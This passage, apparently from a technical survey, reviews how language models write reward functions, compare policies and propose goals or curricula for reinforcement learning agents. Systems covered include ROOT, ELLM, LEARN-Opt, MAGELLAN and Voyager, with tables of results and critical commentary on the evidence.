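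Most viewers preferred this slower gait to that of Eureka's highest-scoring policy, which came from its original best reward. The viewers were 20 students from outside the project who compared a single pair of videos, so the evidence is limited.

A person can also just choose between videos. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes six rewards per round, and the person picks the best and worst of the resulting policies. The model then receives the rewards behind those two policies, along with training data and a summary of how earlier winners differed. Picking the best of six takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the rest takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners adds four, for a total of 49. Methods that learn a reward from preferences without a language model needed over 30 times as many comparisons to do as well.

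Most of those tests used simulated people who chose according to the benchmark's own scores. But Yu, Tan and colleagues had real people train a humanoid to jump like a human, a task with no obvious score. The humanoid learned to bend both legs and land stably, and a clear majority of participants preferred its jump to that of a baseline without the feedback loop. However, someone has to watch 30 videos for one search, and more if there are more candidates.

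### Preferences from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, can do some of this watching. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues at Sony AI used one to compare policies in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The researchers point out that a fitness metric for this goal isn't necessarily simpler to design than the reward.

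Their system runs for four rounds. In each, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and a filter selects five to train policies. GPT-4.1 then compares the five policies in all ten pairs. For each pair, it receives game data and 15-second clips from, at most, the first three minutes of driving, and describes how the two cars behave. A language model reads all the descriptions and picks a winner. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the ten results into a ranking. One of the authors watches the top policy and comments on it, and GPT-4o uses the comments and training data to write the next ten rewards.

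The benchmark was GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward function experts had refined over time. Each new agent started last in races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran the system ten times. They also tested a version with no human comments and a version with only one reward per round, which needs no comparisons.

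| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's comparisons and human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Human comments, one reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model's comparisons, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments seem to have mattered more than the comparisons. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, most of the final agents collided too much or left the track too often. Comparing several candidates may have raised the number of agents that beat GT Sophy, but the difference between one and three out of ten could easily be due to chance.

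To check GPT-4.1's comparisons, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of policies from the experiment. The model agreed with them 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the people and 50% for guessing. The model's agreement with people fell to 71% without the video and to 63% with the video alone, so its judgements depended mostly on the game's data, such as the cars' positions. This worked because the developers had named and documented those variables carefully. On a robot with fewer sensors, the model would have to rely more on the video.

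The filter probably contributed little, because its score only became a useful predictor after about 100 comparisons and each run collected at most 40. The filter scores each new reward by how often the reward agrees with the model's earlier choices, using the alignment measure that Muslimani and colleagues proposed. A reward that agrees with P of D earlier choices scores (2P − D)/D, so agreeing with 30 out of 40 gives 0.5.

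### Success measures written by the model

A language model can also write the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that does this. It takes a description of the robot and a sentence stating the goal, but no source code or success measure.

LEARN-Opt writes eight reward functions and trains a policy on each. A language model then reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement. It writes code to compute the measurement from the recorded data and separate code to rank the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this to get three evaluators, each of which votes for the best candidate. The winner's code and scores go back to the model, which writes eight variations for the same evaluators to judge. This continues for five rounds.

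Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They retrained each final reward with four new random seeds and scored the resulting policies with measures they had written themselves. Eureka also used those measures during its search.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
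|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

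LEARN-Opt's best run beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, and its average run was worse on all five. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they used their own success measures to identify the best run. A user without such a measure can't do that, and should expect a result closer to the average unless they have another way to choose.

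Giving LEARN-Opt the human measures made its results much more consistent on two tasks. In retraining with the seed used in the search, the ant's average speed rose from 6.27 to 8.12, and its standard deviation across runs fell from 2.40 to 0.42. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.64 to 0.35. This suggests that the model's own measures sometimes led it to choose poor rewards.

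All five tasks also have fairly obvious measures of success. In "Run forward as fast as possible", the measure is almost explicit: speed. For the pole task, Cardenoso and Caarls even state in the description that upright means an angle of zero. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can turn a clear goal into code. A goal with no obvious measure, such as good sportsmanship or a natural gait, would be a harder test.

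### ROOT's experiment tree

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, work on behaviours that are easier to recognise than to measure, such as a four-legged robot's trot. A robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones. It moves forward and earns a high reward, but it isn't trotting. They call the difference between the requested and the learned behaviour the behavioural gap, and define it as

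Δ_H(r; T) = E[d_H(τ, T)].

Here r is the reward function, T is the requested behaviour and τ is a rollout, one recorded run of the policy trained on r. The distance d_H measures how far a rollout departs from what the user had in mind, with zero for a perfect match. The gap is the average distance over rollouts. If a user assigned a distance of 1 to every rollout with dragging legs and 0 to the rest, a policy that dragged its legs in three runs out of ten would have a gap of 0.3.

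In the reward design problem, the negative of this gap would serve as the fitness function F. But d_H exists only in the user's mind, and ROOT never computes it. Instead, the search relies on written descriptions of what the robot does wrong:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 expands the request into a more detailed specification, including likely ways to fail. It then writes a first batch of rewards, and PPO trains a policy on each.
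2. Every experiment goes into a tree, where each reward is a revision of the one above it. The record contains the code, the policy, the training data, a description of the behaviour and the lessons drawn from it. Failed experiments stay in the tree.
3. To choose the next experiment, Claude plays three roles. A Proposer reads the records and suggests which reward to revise and how. A Critic has to name at least one experiment the Proposer overlooked and one flaw in the plan. After some debate, a Strategist settles on a plan with exact formulas and states what result would refute it.
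4. Claude writes the new reward, and PPO trains a policy on it from scratch.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the policy from several angles and describes how it differs from the request. The result joins the tree, and the search returns to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, ROOT compares the descriptions and returns the policy that seems closest to the request.

RF-Agent and ROOT both search a tree, but RF-Agent chooses where to search next with a formula based on fitness scores, while ROOT uses its notes. ROOT instructs the Proposer to trust the simulator's measurements when they contradict the video description, for instance about whether a robot is moving at all.

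### What ROOT achieved

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks against five other methods, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write rewards or judge behaviour. Eureka, Text2Reward, L2R and CARD write reward code, while LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences. Two tasks were to run or hop as fast as possible. In the other five, a Unitree Go2 robot dog or a simulated four-legged "ant" had to move in a particular way.

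The table shows how accurately each policy produced the requested gait, as a percentage computed from simulator data. The number in brackets is the average rating from three vision-language models, which scored posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5.

| Gait | Eureka | Text2Reward | L2R | CARD | LAPP | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot (Go2) | 79.6 (4.67) | 78.1 (4.50) | 9.8 (4.61) | 79.5 (4.67) | 0.0 (3.94) | 86.8 (4.67) |
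| Pace (Go2) | 74.9 (4.56) | 77.5 (4.39) | 13.7 (4.39) | 76.1 (4.50) | 7.5 (4.17) | 78.4 (4.50) |
| Canter (Go2) | 0.8 (2.78) | 67.8 (2.72) | 1.4 (2.22) | 19.1 (3.50) | 70.8 (3.22) | 70.5 (3.61) |
| Crab crawl (ant) | 1.8 (2.56) | 65.2 (2.72) | 32.3 (3.67) | 1.4 (2.56) | 31.2 (3.39) | 47.7 (4.44) |
| Spider creep (ant) | 1.0 (2.06) | 15.9 (3.56) | 35.0 (3.56) | 12.6 (1.17) | 54.4 (3.89) | 35.5 (3.89) |

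ROOT is the only method that does reasonably well on every gait, and it ranks first or second in accuracy on all of them. Eureka does well on the trot and the pace but almost completely fails on the other three. This would be expected if Eureka's fitness function measured something like forward speed, which doesn't capture those gaits, but Sadikoglu and colleagues don't state which function they gave it.

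ROOT's prompt also supplies part of the reward design for the trot and the pace. It requires 6 to 12 reward components, including one for the timing of foot contacts, which someone had already identified as important to reward.

The paper's error margins come from running one selected policy several times, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the whole search were repeated. Cardenoso and Caarls found large differences between repeated searches, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

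ROOT's memory of past experiments seems to matter a lot. Without it, average accuracy on the canter, crab crawl and spider creep fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. Removing the video descriptions as well reduced accuracy to 1.9%. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test ROOT with memory but without video, so it isn't clear how much the video descriptions add to the full system.

### When the panel and the measurements disagree

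On the crab crawl, Text2Reward's policy is more accurate than ROOT's (65.2% against 47.7%), but the panel rates ROOT's much higher (4.44 against 2.72), possibly because the two scores measure different things. The accuracy score measures whether the legs on each side touch the ground together, which is not part of the instruction. The instruction is to crawl sideways with coordinated legs and a low, stable body, and the accuracy score doesn't measure how low the body is.

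A difference in posture alone could barely explain the gap between the panel's ratings. Each rating is the average of posture and coordination, so the two add up to 8.88 for ROOT and 5.44 for Text2Reward. If the coordination ratings were equal, Text2Reward's posture rating could be at most 1.56, because ROOT's can't exceed 5. A rating of 1 means the robot has fallen, flipped over or got stuck. Text2Reward's ant could have fallen without lowering its accuracy score, because that score only counts the time when the ant is moving. Otherwise, the panel must have rated Text2Reward's coordination lower even though its foot contacts matched the target pattern better. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

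The trot shows a different problem, since its instruction does specify which legs should move together. The panel gave LAPP's policy 3.94 although its accuracy was 0.0%, and gave L2R's policy 4.61, nearly the same as ROOT's, although L2R's accuracy was 9.8%. Sadikoglu and colleagues sensibly conclude that the panel's ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. But the accuracy scores are also hard to interpret, because each is the product of four scores, for survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. A perfect trot at the wrong speed could therefore score close to zero.

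These high ratings affect the paper's main comparison. ROOT's average rating over all seven tasks is 4.14, against 3.56 for L2R, the best of the other methods. L2R's average depends heavily on its ratings for the trot and the pace, where its accuracy was below 14%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed the videos during ROOT's search, and a separate panel of Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V scored the outcome. But Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, and vision-language models in general may miss the same things. Because ROOT chooses its final policy using one such model's assessments, it could have an advantage when other vision-language models do the scoring. Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, also separates the two roles. GPT-5 breaks the instruction into subtasks, scores each on video and selects the reward with the highest average, and GPT-4.1 then scores the final policies. Both models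 come from OpenAI, so the separation is probably weaker than ROOT's.

Human viewers are a better check. Sadikoglu and colleagues showed people pairs of unlabeled videos of the canter, crab crawl and spider creep, one from ROOT and one from another method. Excluding ties, people chose ROOT 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The panel's ratings suggested a stronger preference. On the same three tasks, the panel rated ROOT above the other method in 14 of 15 comparisons and equal in the last. Both results can be right, because an average rating hides disagreements that show up in individual votes. But 51% is practically even, and the comparisons included policies that had hardly produced the gait at all.

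### What remains for people to do

| Method | What the model takes over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka with comments | Turning comments into reward code | Watch each policy and explain what is wrong |
| ICPL | Working out why one policy was better than another | Pick the best and worst policy in each round |
| Gran Turismo system | Choosing the best policy in each round | Comment on that policy and document the game's data |
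| LEARN-Opt | Writing the success measure and choosing within a search | Describe the robot and choose between searches |
| ROOT | Finding faults on video and choosing the final policy | Describe the behaviour and, for some gaits, specify what to reward |

The models now do most of the repetitive work of comparing candidates. Deciding what counts as good behaviour is harder to automate, and the Gran Turismo results got much worse when nobody commented on the driving. LEARN-Opt and ROOT can finish a search without human feedback, but researchers needed human-written measures or human viewers to find out how well the searches had worked. A user with neither would have to accept the model's choice or watch the final policy and judge it.

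## How ELLM turns suggested goals into rewards

Every system described so far needs a person to say what the agent should do. People who start an unfamiliar video game usually manage without instructions, because they recognise most of what they see. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this recognition helps. They built a platform game with ladders, spikes, a pink monster, a key and a door, and asked players to finish it quickly without telling them how. Players took 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all fetched the key before going to the door.

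Dubey and colleagues then redrew the game to hide different visual clues, with 120 new players for each version. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, players took 4.3 minutes on average, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key first. When decoy blocks also hid where the objects were, the average rose to 7.7 minutes. With all the visual clues gone, players averaged 20 minutes and died about 40 times each, compared with 3 in the original.

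A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus showed almost no such effect. It needed about 4 million actions to finish a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, made no significant difference, because the agent had started without any knowledge of keys or ladders.

This kind of knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

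In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried to take this exploration prior from text. Unlike a novelty bonus, their method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), rewards the agent only for things that a language model suggests doing in the current situation. For example, it rewards drinking from a lake but not from a tree. The agent has no task at this stage and is supposed to learn skills that will make later tasks easier.

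### One step of ELLM

Du and colleagues mainly tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. One step of training goes like this:

1. A captioner, which is a program or model that describes game states or events in words, lists what the agent sees, faces and carries. In Crafter it reads this from the simulator. Suppose the agent sees a tree, a cow and water, and is facing the cow.
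2. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, receives this description with a list of possible verbs, two worked examples and the question of what to do. It answers with a list of goals, such as "chop tree", "attack cow" and "drink water".
3. ELLM deletes any goal the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The policy chooses an action from the image and the description. In one variant it also receives the list of goals.
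5. A second captioner describes what the agent just did. In Crafter, this is simply the name of the action, such as "attack cow".
6. Another model, SentenceBERT, converts the caption and each remaining goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. ELLM compares the caption with every goal and bases the reward on the closest match.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a caption c and goals g₁ to g_k, with E as the embedding,

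sim(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

r = max sim(c, gᵢ) if this is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real embeddings have many more dimensions. The agent has already chopped a tree, so two goals remain: "attack cow", with embedding (0.8, 0.6), and "drink water", with embedding (−0.6, 0.8). The agent attacks the cow, and a free-form captioner describes this as "hit the cow", with embedding (0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching components. The caption's similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to "attack cow" and −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28 to "drink water". The higher similarity exceeds the threshold, set here at 0.5, so the reward is 0.96. Hitting the cow again earns nothing, because "attack cow" is no longer on the list.

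ELLM can let Codex suggest any goal, which Du and colleagues call open-ended generation. ELLM also has a closed form, which asks the language model about one possible goal at a time and accepts the goal if "yes" is a more probable answer than "no". Someone has to list all the possible goals beforehand, but ELLM can store the answers and reuse them.

ELLM needs suggestions at every step, so it is important to store answers. At 0.02 seconds per query, the queries for a run of 5 million steps would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues stored answers and shared them between runs. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), Zheng, Henaff and colleagues had a model label a tiny share of observations in the background.

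### Results in Crafter

Crafter normally has 17 actions. One of them, "do", performs whatever action suits the object in front of the agent, which builds in a lot of human knowledge. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, bringing the total to 260 actions, many of them nonsense like "eat zombie" or "drink furnace". An agent that explores at random now wastes most of its time, so common sense can help more.

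Per episode, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or placing a table, without having seen the list. With an oracle that suggested every sensible goal from the game's own list, agents unlocked 9. With each of three methods that reward novelty, including random network distillation (RND), they unlocked fewer than 3.

One of those three, an especially useful comparison, rewards the agent once per episode for each combination of verb and noun it tries on the right object, whether or not the combination makes sense. ELLM also rewards actions described in words once per episode, so most of the difference between the two probably comes from the language model's choice of goals.

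The pretrained agents were also useful for later tasks. Training them further on a new task worked poorly for every method, as the agents tended to unlearn what they could already do. Du and colleagues instead trained a new agent from scratch and took half of its exploratory actions from the old policy. On seven tasks, such as making a wooden sword or planting two saplings in a row, only ELLM had some success on all of them. The best version had extra help from a list of subgoals for each task, but the version without this list also had some success on every task.

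### How good the suggestions were

Du and colleagues sorted the suggested goals and the rewarded goals into four groups, for the original prompt and for one with fewer examples.

| Type of goal | Original prompt: suggested | Original prompt: rewarded | Leaner prompt: suggested | Leaner prompt: rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
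| Senseless | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

With the original prompt, about a third of the rewards were for senseless actions such as mining grass. This happens because ELLM counts an action in Crafter as successful if the agent tries it in front of the right object, even if the action has no effect. Grass is easy to find, so the reward for trying to mine it is easy to get. With either prompt, a senseless suggestion led to a reward about twice as often as a good one.

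People also supplied many of the good goals. The two worked examples in the original prompt contain seven goals, including "chop tree" and "drink water". The agents earned rewards for ten different good actions, but six of those were in the examples, so Codex came up with only four on its own.

The leaner prompt, which has one example with two goals, tests how much this matters. The share of good suggestions fell by almost half, but the agents unlocked about as many achievements as before, so they hadn't depended on the missing examples. The prompt also included an instruction to use knowledge of Minecraft, nine rules, and "eat skeleton" as something to avoid, so it didn't simply give Codex less help. Du and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

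Surprisingly, the agents did as well when more than half of their rewards were for nonsense. Perhaps a senseless goal does little harm if it is rewarded only once per episode. Mining grass takes a moment and doesn't help with later goals, while chopping a tree provides wood for the next one. With the original prompt, Codex suggested 51 different actions, only 15 of them good. That list is still much shorter than the 260 actions available, which may be enough to keep the agents from spending most of their time on nonsense.

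Deleting achieved goals was essential. Without that step, the agents kept repeating a few easy goals, much like an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops a key to collect a shaping bonus. ELLM's exploration therefore depends on both the language model's suggestions and a simple novelty rule that Du and colleagues wrote by hand.

A missing suggestion can do more damage than a senseless one. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone for better tools. A novelty bonus would reward an agent that made a pickaxe by accident, but ELLM would not. In the princess game, assumptions about what mattered similarly kept people from looking elsewhere. Du and colleagues suggest combining ELLM with a novelty bonus such as RND, or telling the model what the agent has achieved so far.

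Most of these experiments relied on a perfect captioner with access to the simulator. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. With it, ELLM missed 11% of achievements on average and rewarded some that hadn't happened. ELLM missed "chop grass" every time because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, which wasn't similar enough to the goal's wording. The agents did worse with this captioner but still fairly well.

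### Tidying a house

The second test used Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot has to put misplaced household objects where they belong without being told where that is. The correct locations come from asking many people where they would put each object. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The robot could only move, turn, look up or down, and pick up or put down an object, so the names of its actions gave no hint about where objects belong.

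ELLM used the yes/no form here, with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The program queried the model about whether each object should go in each possible place. The robot then earned rewards for picking up misplaced objects and for putting them in places for which the model's answer was yes.

| Task | Misplaced objects | Right places approved | Wrong places rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
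| 2 | lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | cans of Pepsi, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50% | 94.0% |
| 4 | chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

Each task has only a few right places, so one answer can change the first figure a lot. For instance, six out of seven is 85.7%. Some of the model's errors are also debatable, since people disagree about where a vase belongs.

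Even with high rejection rates, the robot can often be rewarded for putting an object in the wrong place, because most places are wrong for any given object. If an object had one right place and 20 wrong ones, rejecting 94% of the wrong ones would still leave 1.2 of them approved on average. The robot would get the same reward for using those as for using the right one.

Even so, ELLM put more objects in the right place during pretraining than the novelty methods on three of the four tasks. Its lead was largest on the first two, where the model had approved more of the correct places. This fits the idea that better suggestions lead to better exploration, whereas the results with the leaner prompt in Crafter suggested that accuracy hardly mattered. The results may differ because a wrong suggestion in Housekeep directly teaches the robot to put things in the wrong place. With only four tasks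 and different objects in each, it's also possible that the first two were easier.

### Replacing queries with code or a trained planner

Later work has tried to generate suggestions more efficiently and make them better suited to the game. In Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, the language model writes a Python program that reads a description of the screen and returns three goals with priorities, which the model updates every 2 million steps. The model also marks which actions suit each goal, and the system, called SGRL, blocks most of the others for part of the training. SGRL feeds the goals into the policy, which learns from the game's own reward. Unlike ELLM, it uses the goals to guide exploration without creating rewards from them.

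The tests used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter with the original 17 actions. Its standard score is

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1,

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Rare achievements count heavily. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds raises the score as much as going from 49% to 99% on something easier.

In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) then replaced SGRL's program with a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they trained on 2 million pairs of goal lists. In each pair, one list came from the program and suited the moment, and the other was worse, such as a list from earlier or later in the same episode.

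| Method | Score after 5 million steps | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, without a language model | 24.8 ± 5.7 | 13,530 |
| Vision-language model before training | 26.7 ± 3.3 | – |
| ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 90 |
| SGRL | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 1,850 |
| Vision-language model after training | 34.9 ± 0.7 | – |

ELLM's advantage over learning without a language model is much smaller here than in its original tests. The baseline, PPO, received the game's reward for each new achievement, and there were far fewer nonsensical actions to avoid. This was also a weaker version of ELLM, which queried its language model only once every 200 steps to save time. Still, ELLM probably has less to add when an environment already provides frequent rewards and sensible actions.

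The scores compare methods after the same number of steps, which favours slower methods. At the speeds in the table, 5 million steps take PPO about 6 minutes, SGRL 45 minutes and ELLM more than 15 hours. PPO could take over 36 million steps in the time SGRL needs for 5 million. This comparison would be reasonable on a real robot, where steps are hard to collect, but in a fast simulator it leaves out computing time, which is the main constraint.

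The trained vision-language model scored only slightly higher than SGRL, and collecting its training data took 90 million steps in the same game, 18 times as many as the test. The more interesting result is that training raised the model's score by 8 points, because its general knowledge had helped little before it saw examples from the game.

SGRL's tests also show the risk of following suggestions too closely. After 10 million steps, SGRL scored 43.9. A version that always blocked the actions the model marked as irrelevant scored 38.5, below the 40.0 scored by a version that blocked none. Strict blocking did help early in training, when the policy had little experience.

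### Limiting the damage from wrong suggestions

Potential-based shaping offers another way to keep a model's mistakes from changing what the agent ends up learning. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model split a task into subgoals and estimate how close each state s is to the current subgoal g. This estimate, multiplied by a constant, becomes the potential Φ(s, g), and the bonus for moving to state s′ is

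F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

They argue that wrong estimates can then slow learning but can't change the best policy. This is true while the subgoal stays the same, but not when it changes. Suppose picking up a key raises the agent's score for "get the key" to 1, and its score for the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.2. The agent has collected bonuses up to 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so it keeps the other 0.8, ignoring discounting. If it can drop the key and the planner then assigns "get the key" again, the agent might be able to repeat this.

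Computing the bonus as γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), with the new subgoal g′ for the new state, would fix the problem. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result numerically, but their example had three states and no subgoals, so the error couldn't show up.

They also tested subgoal quality on 20 small grid tasks, using the model Qwen-2.5 14B. On average, its plans covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals, and 5.3 of the 8 subgoals in each plan matched none of them. The test matches subgoals by shared words, so it probably counts some good paraphrases as errors. In a trial run of the full system, the program that checked whether the agent had finished a subgoal failed to match the planner's wording, just as ELLM failed to match "collect sapling" with "chop grass".

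### Working from images

ELLM needs a captioner, and its agents in Crafter also had actions with names like "attack cow". A robot with a camera and motors normally has neither. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for both by asking GPT-4 which of two images from the environment is more interesting. A neural network learns to score images from many such choices, and this score becomes the reward. The agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, so it can estimate how interesting a situation will be before reaching it.

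When the score was the only reward, an agent in a game that required opening a chest with a key often brought the key to the chest and then stayed there. Being there with the key already counted as interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the episode. SENSEI adds a second reward for situations where several copies of the world model make different predictions, and gives it more weight once the agent has reached somewhere interesting. The agent then tries new things there and opens the chest more often.

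SENSEI also worked on a simulated robot arm at a desk. Over 1 million steps, the arm interacted with most objects more often under SENSEI than under RND or Plan2Explore. Plan2Explore rewards only uncertainty, and its arm mostly stretched. SENSEI worked about as well with a description of the desk written by GPT-4 as with one written by a person. However, it needs images for GPT-4 to compare before it can start, and Sancaktar and colleagues collected these with another million steps of Plan2Explore. GPT-4's choices also got worse when the arm blocked the camera's view.

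*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. GPT-4 is given a task, such as opening a microwave, and names the object to interact with, here the door handle. Vision models then mark which pixels belong to that object. The policy learns to reproduce these markings from the camera image, and its error serves as an intrinsic reward. This works like RND, except that only views of the relevant object earn a reward. Dubey and colleagues had recommended something close to this in 2018, after finding that players slowed down more when they couldn't see where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were.

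The markings are often wrong, but the policy only learns from them and never takes them as input, so errors have less effect. With markings from vision models, CDE outperformed all the alternatives on four of five simulated tasks. A real robot arm trained this way succeeded 80% of the time on one task and no longer needed the vision models.

### Choosing goals the agent can learn

A goal can be perfectly sensible and still be a poor choice for practice, because the agent has already mastered it or has no chance of achieving it yet. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. If C(g) is the estimated chance of achieving goal g, progress is

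|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

A goal whose estimated success rises from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.3. A goal that stays at 0.95 scores 0, and so does an impossible goal that stays at 0. The agent usually picks goals in proportion to this score, but sometimes picks at random to discover new ones.

MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict success from the wording of the goal and the objects available, because measuring success separately for thousands of goals would take too many attempts. Practising one goal therefore also updates the estimates for similar ones. The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning.

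Gaven and colleagues tested this in a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible. For instance, the player can't grow a lion if there is no water, because it takes water to grow plants, plants to grow a herbivore and a herbivore to grow a carnivore. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing carnivores, so an agent that chose goals at random would practise them in about 500 of its 500,000 episodes.

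MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of goal, while choosing goals at random and tracking each goal separately did not. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking, which assumes a success rate of zero for every new goal. The only other method to master every type of goal relied on experts who had sorted the goals into types and put all the impossible ones in a single group. It learned faster than MAGELLAN because it could rule out 20,000 goals at once.

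## How Voyager and OMNI choose the next task

In MAGELLAN's text game, an agent can't grow a carnivore until it can grow plants and herbivores. Similarly, in Minecraft, mining diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, mining iron takes a stone pickaxe, and mining stone takes a wooden one. A beginner learns nothing if it keeps trying and failing to mine diamonds, but it also soon stops learning if it only chops wood. What an agent learns therefore depends on its curriculum, the order in which it practises tasks.

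Voyager and OMNI, both from 2023, use a language model to set the agent's curriculum. In Voyager, the model proposes one task at a time and writes a program to carry it out. In OMNI, the model picks out the dull tasks from a long list so that the agent rarely practises them.

### How Voyager handles a task

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, had GPT-4 control a Minecraft character whose only goal was to discover as many different things as possible. Each task goes through these steps:

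1. GPT-4 receives a description of the character's surroundings and inventory, along with lists of completed and failed tasks. It proposes one new task, such as mining three logs. The prompt asks for something novel and interesting but not too hard.
2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program can use ready-made commands, such as one that finds and mines a given type of block, and up to five programs from earlier tasks.
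3. The program runs in the game and produces messages about its progress and any errors. One message might be that making sticks takes two more planks. In one case, the program tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist, and GPT-4 corrected this to a wooden axe after seeing the error.
4. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 receives the task and the character's new state, and decides whether the task is done. If not, it explains what went wrong, and Voyager returns to step 2. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.
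5. If the verdict is "done", Voyager saves the program in its skill library with a short description. For later tasks, it finds relevant programs by comparing embeddings of these descriptions. In 309 test cases, the right program was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

A program in the library can run others. For example, the one for mining cobblestone first checks whether the character has a wooden pickaxe and, if not, runs the program for making one.

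Voyager keeps GPT-4's weights fixed and adds only to its library of programs and its lists of past tasks. It doesn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judges whether each task is done, and this judgment serves in place of a numeric reward by determining which programs Voyager keeps and when it moves on. GPT-4 sometimes judges wrongly, and it occasionally proposes items that don't exist in the game.

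Voyager's prompt also shapes the curriculum that GPT-4 sets. At first, the prompt lists only ten kinds of item from the inventory, most of them needed for early tools. It adds health, hunger and time of day after 15 completed tasks. It also rules out building, planting and trading, because the version of GPT-4 used in Voyager couldn't see images to check the results.

### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues gave each method 160 prompts, with each round of code writing counting as one. Voyager collected 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the three baselines. Each method had only three runs, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Voyager's runs found 58, 63 and 67 items, while AutoGPT's found 11, 22 and 25.

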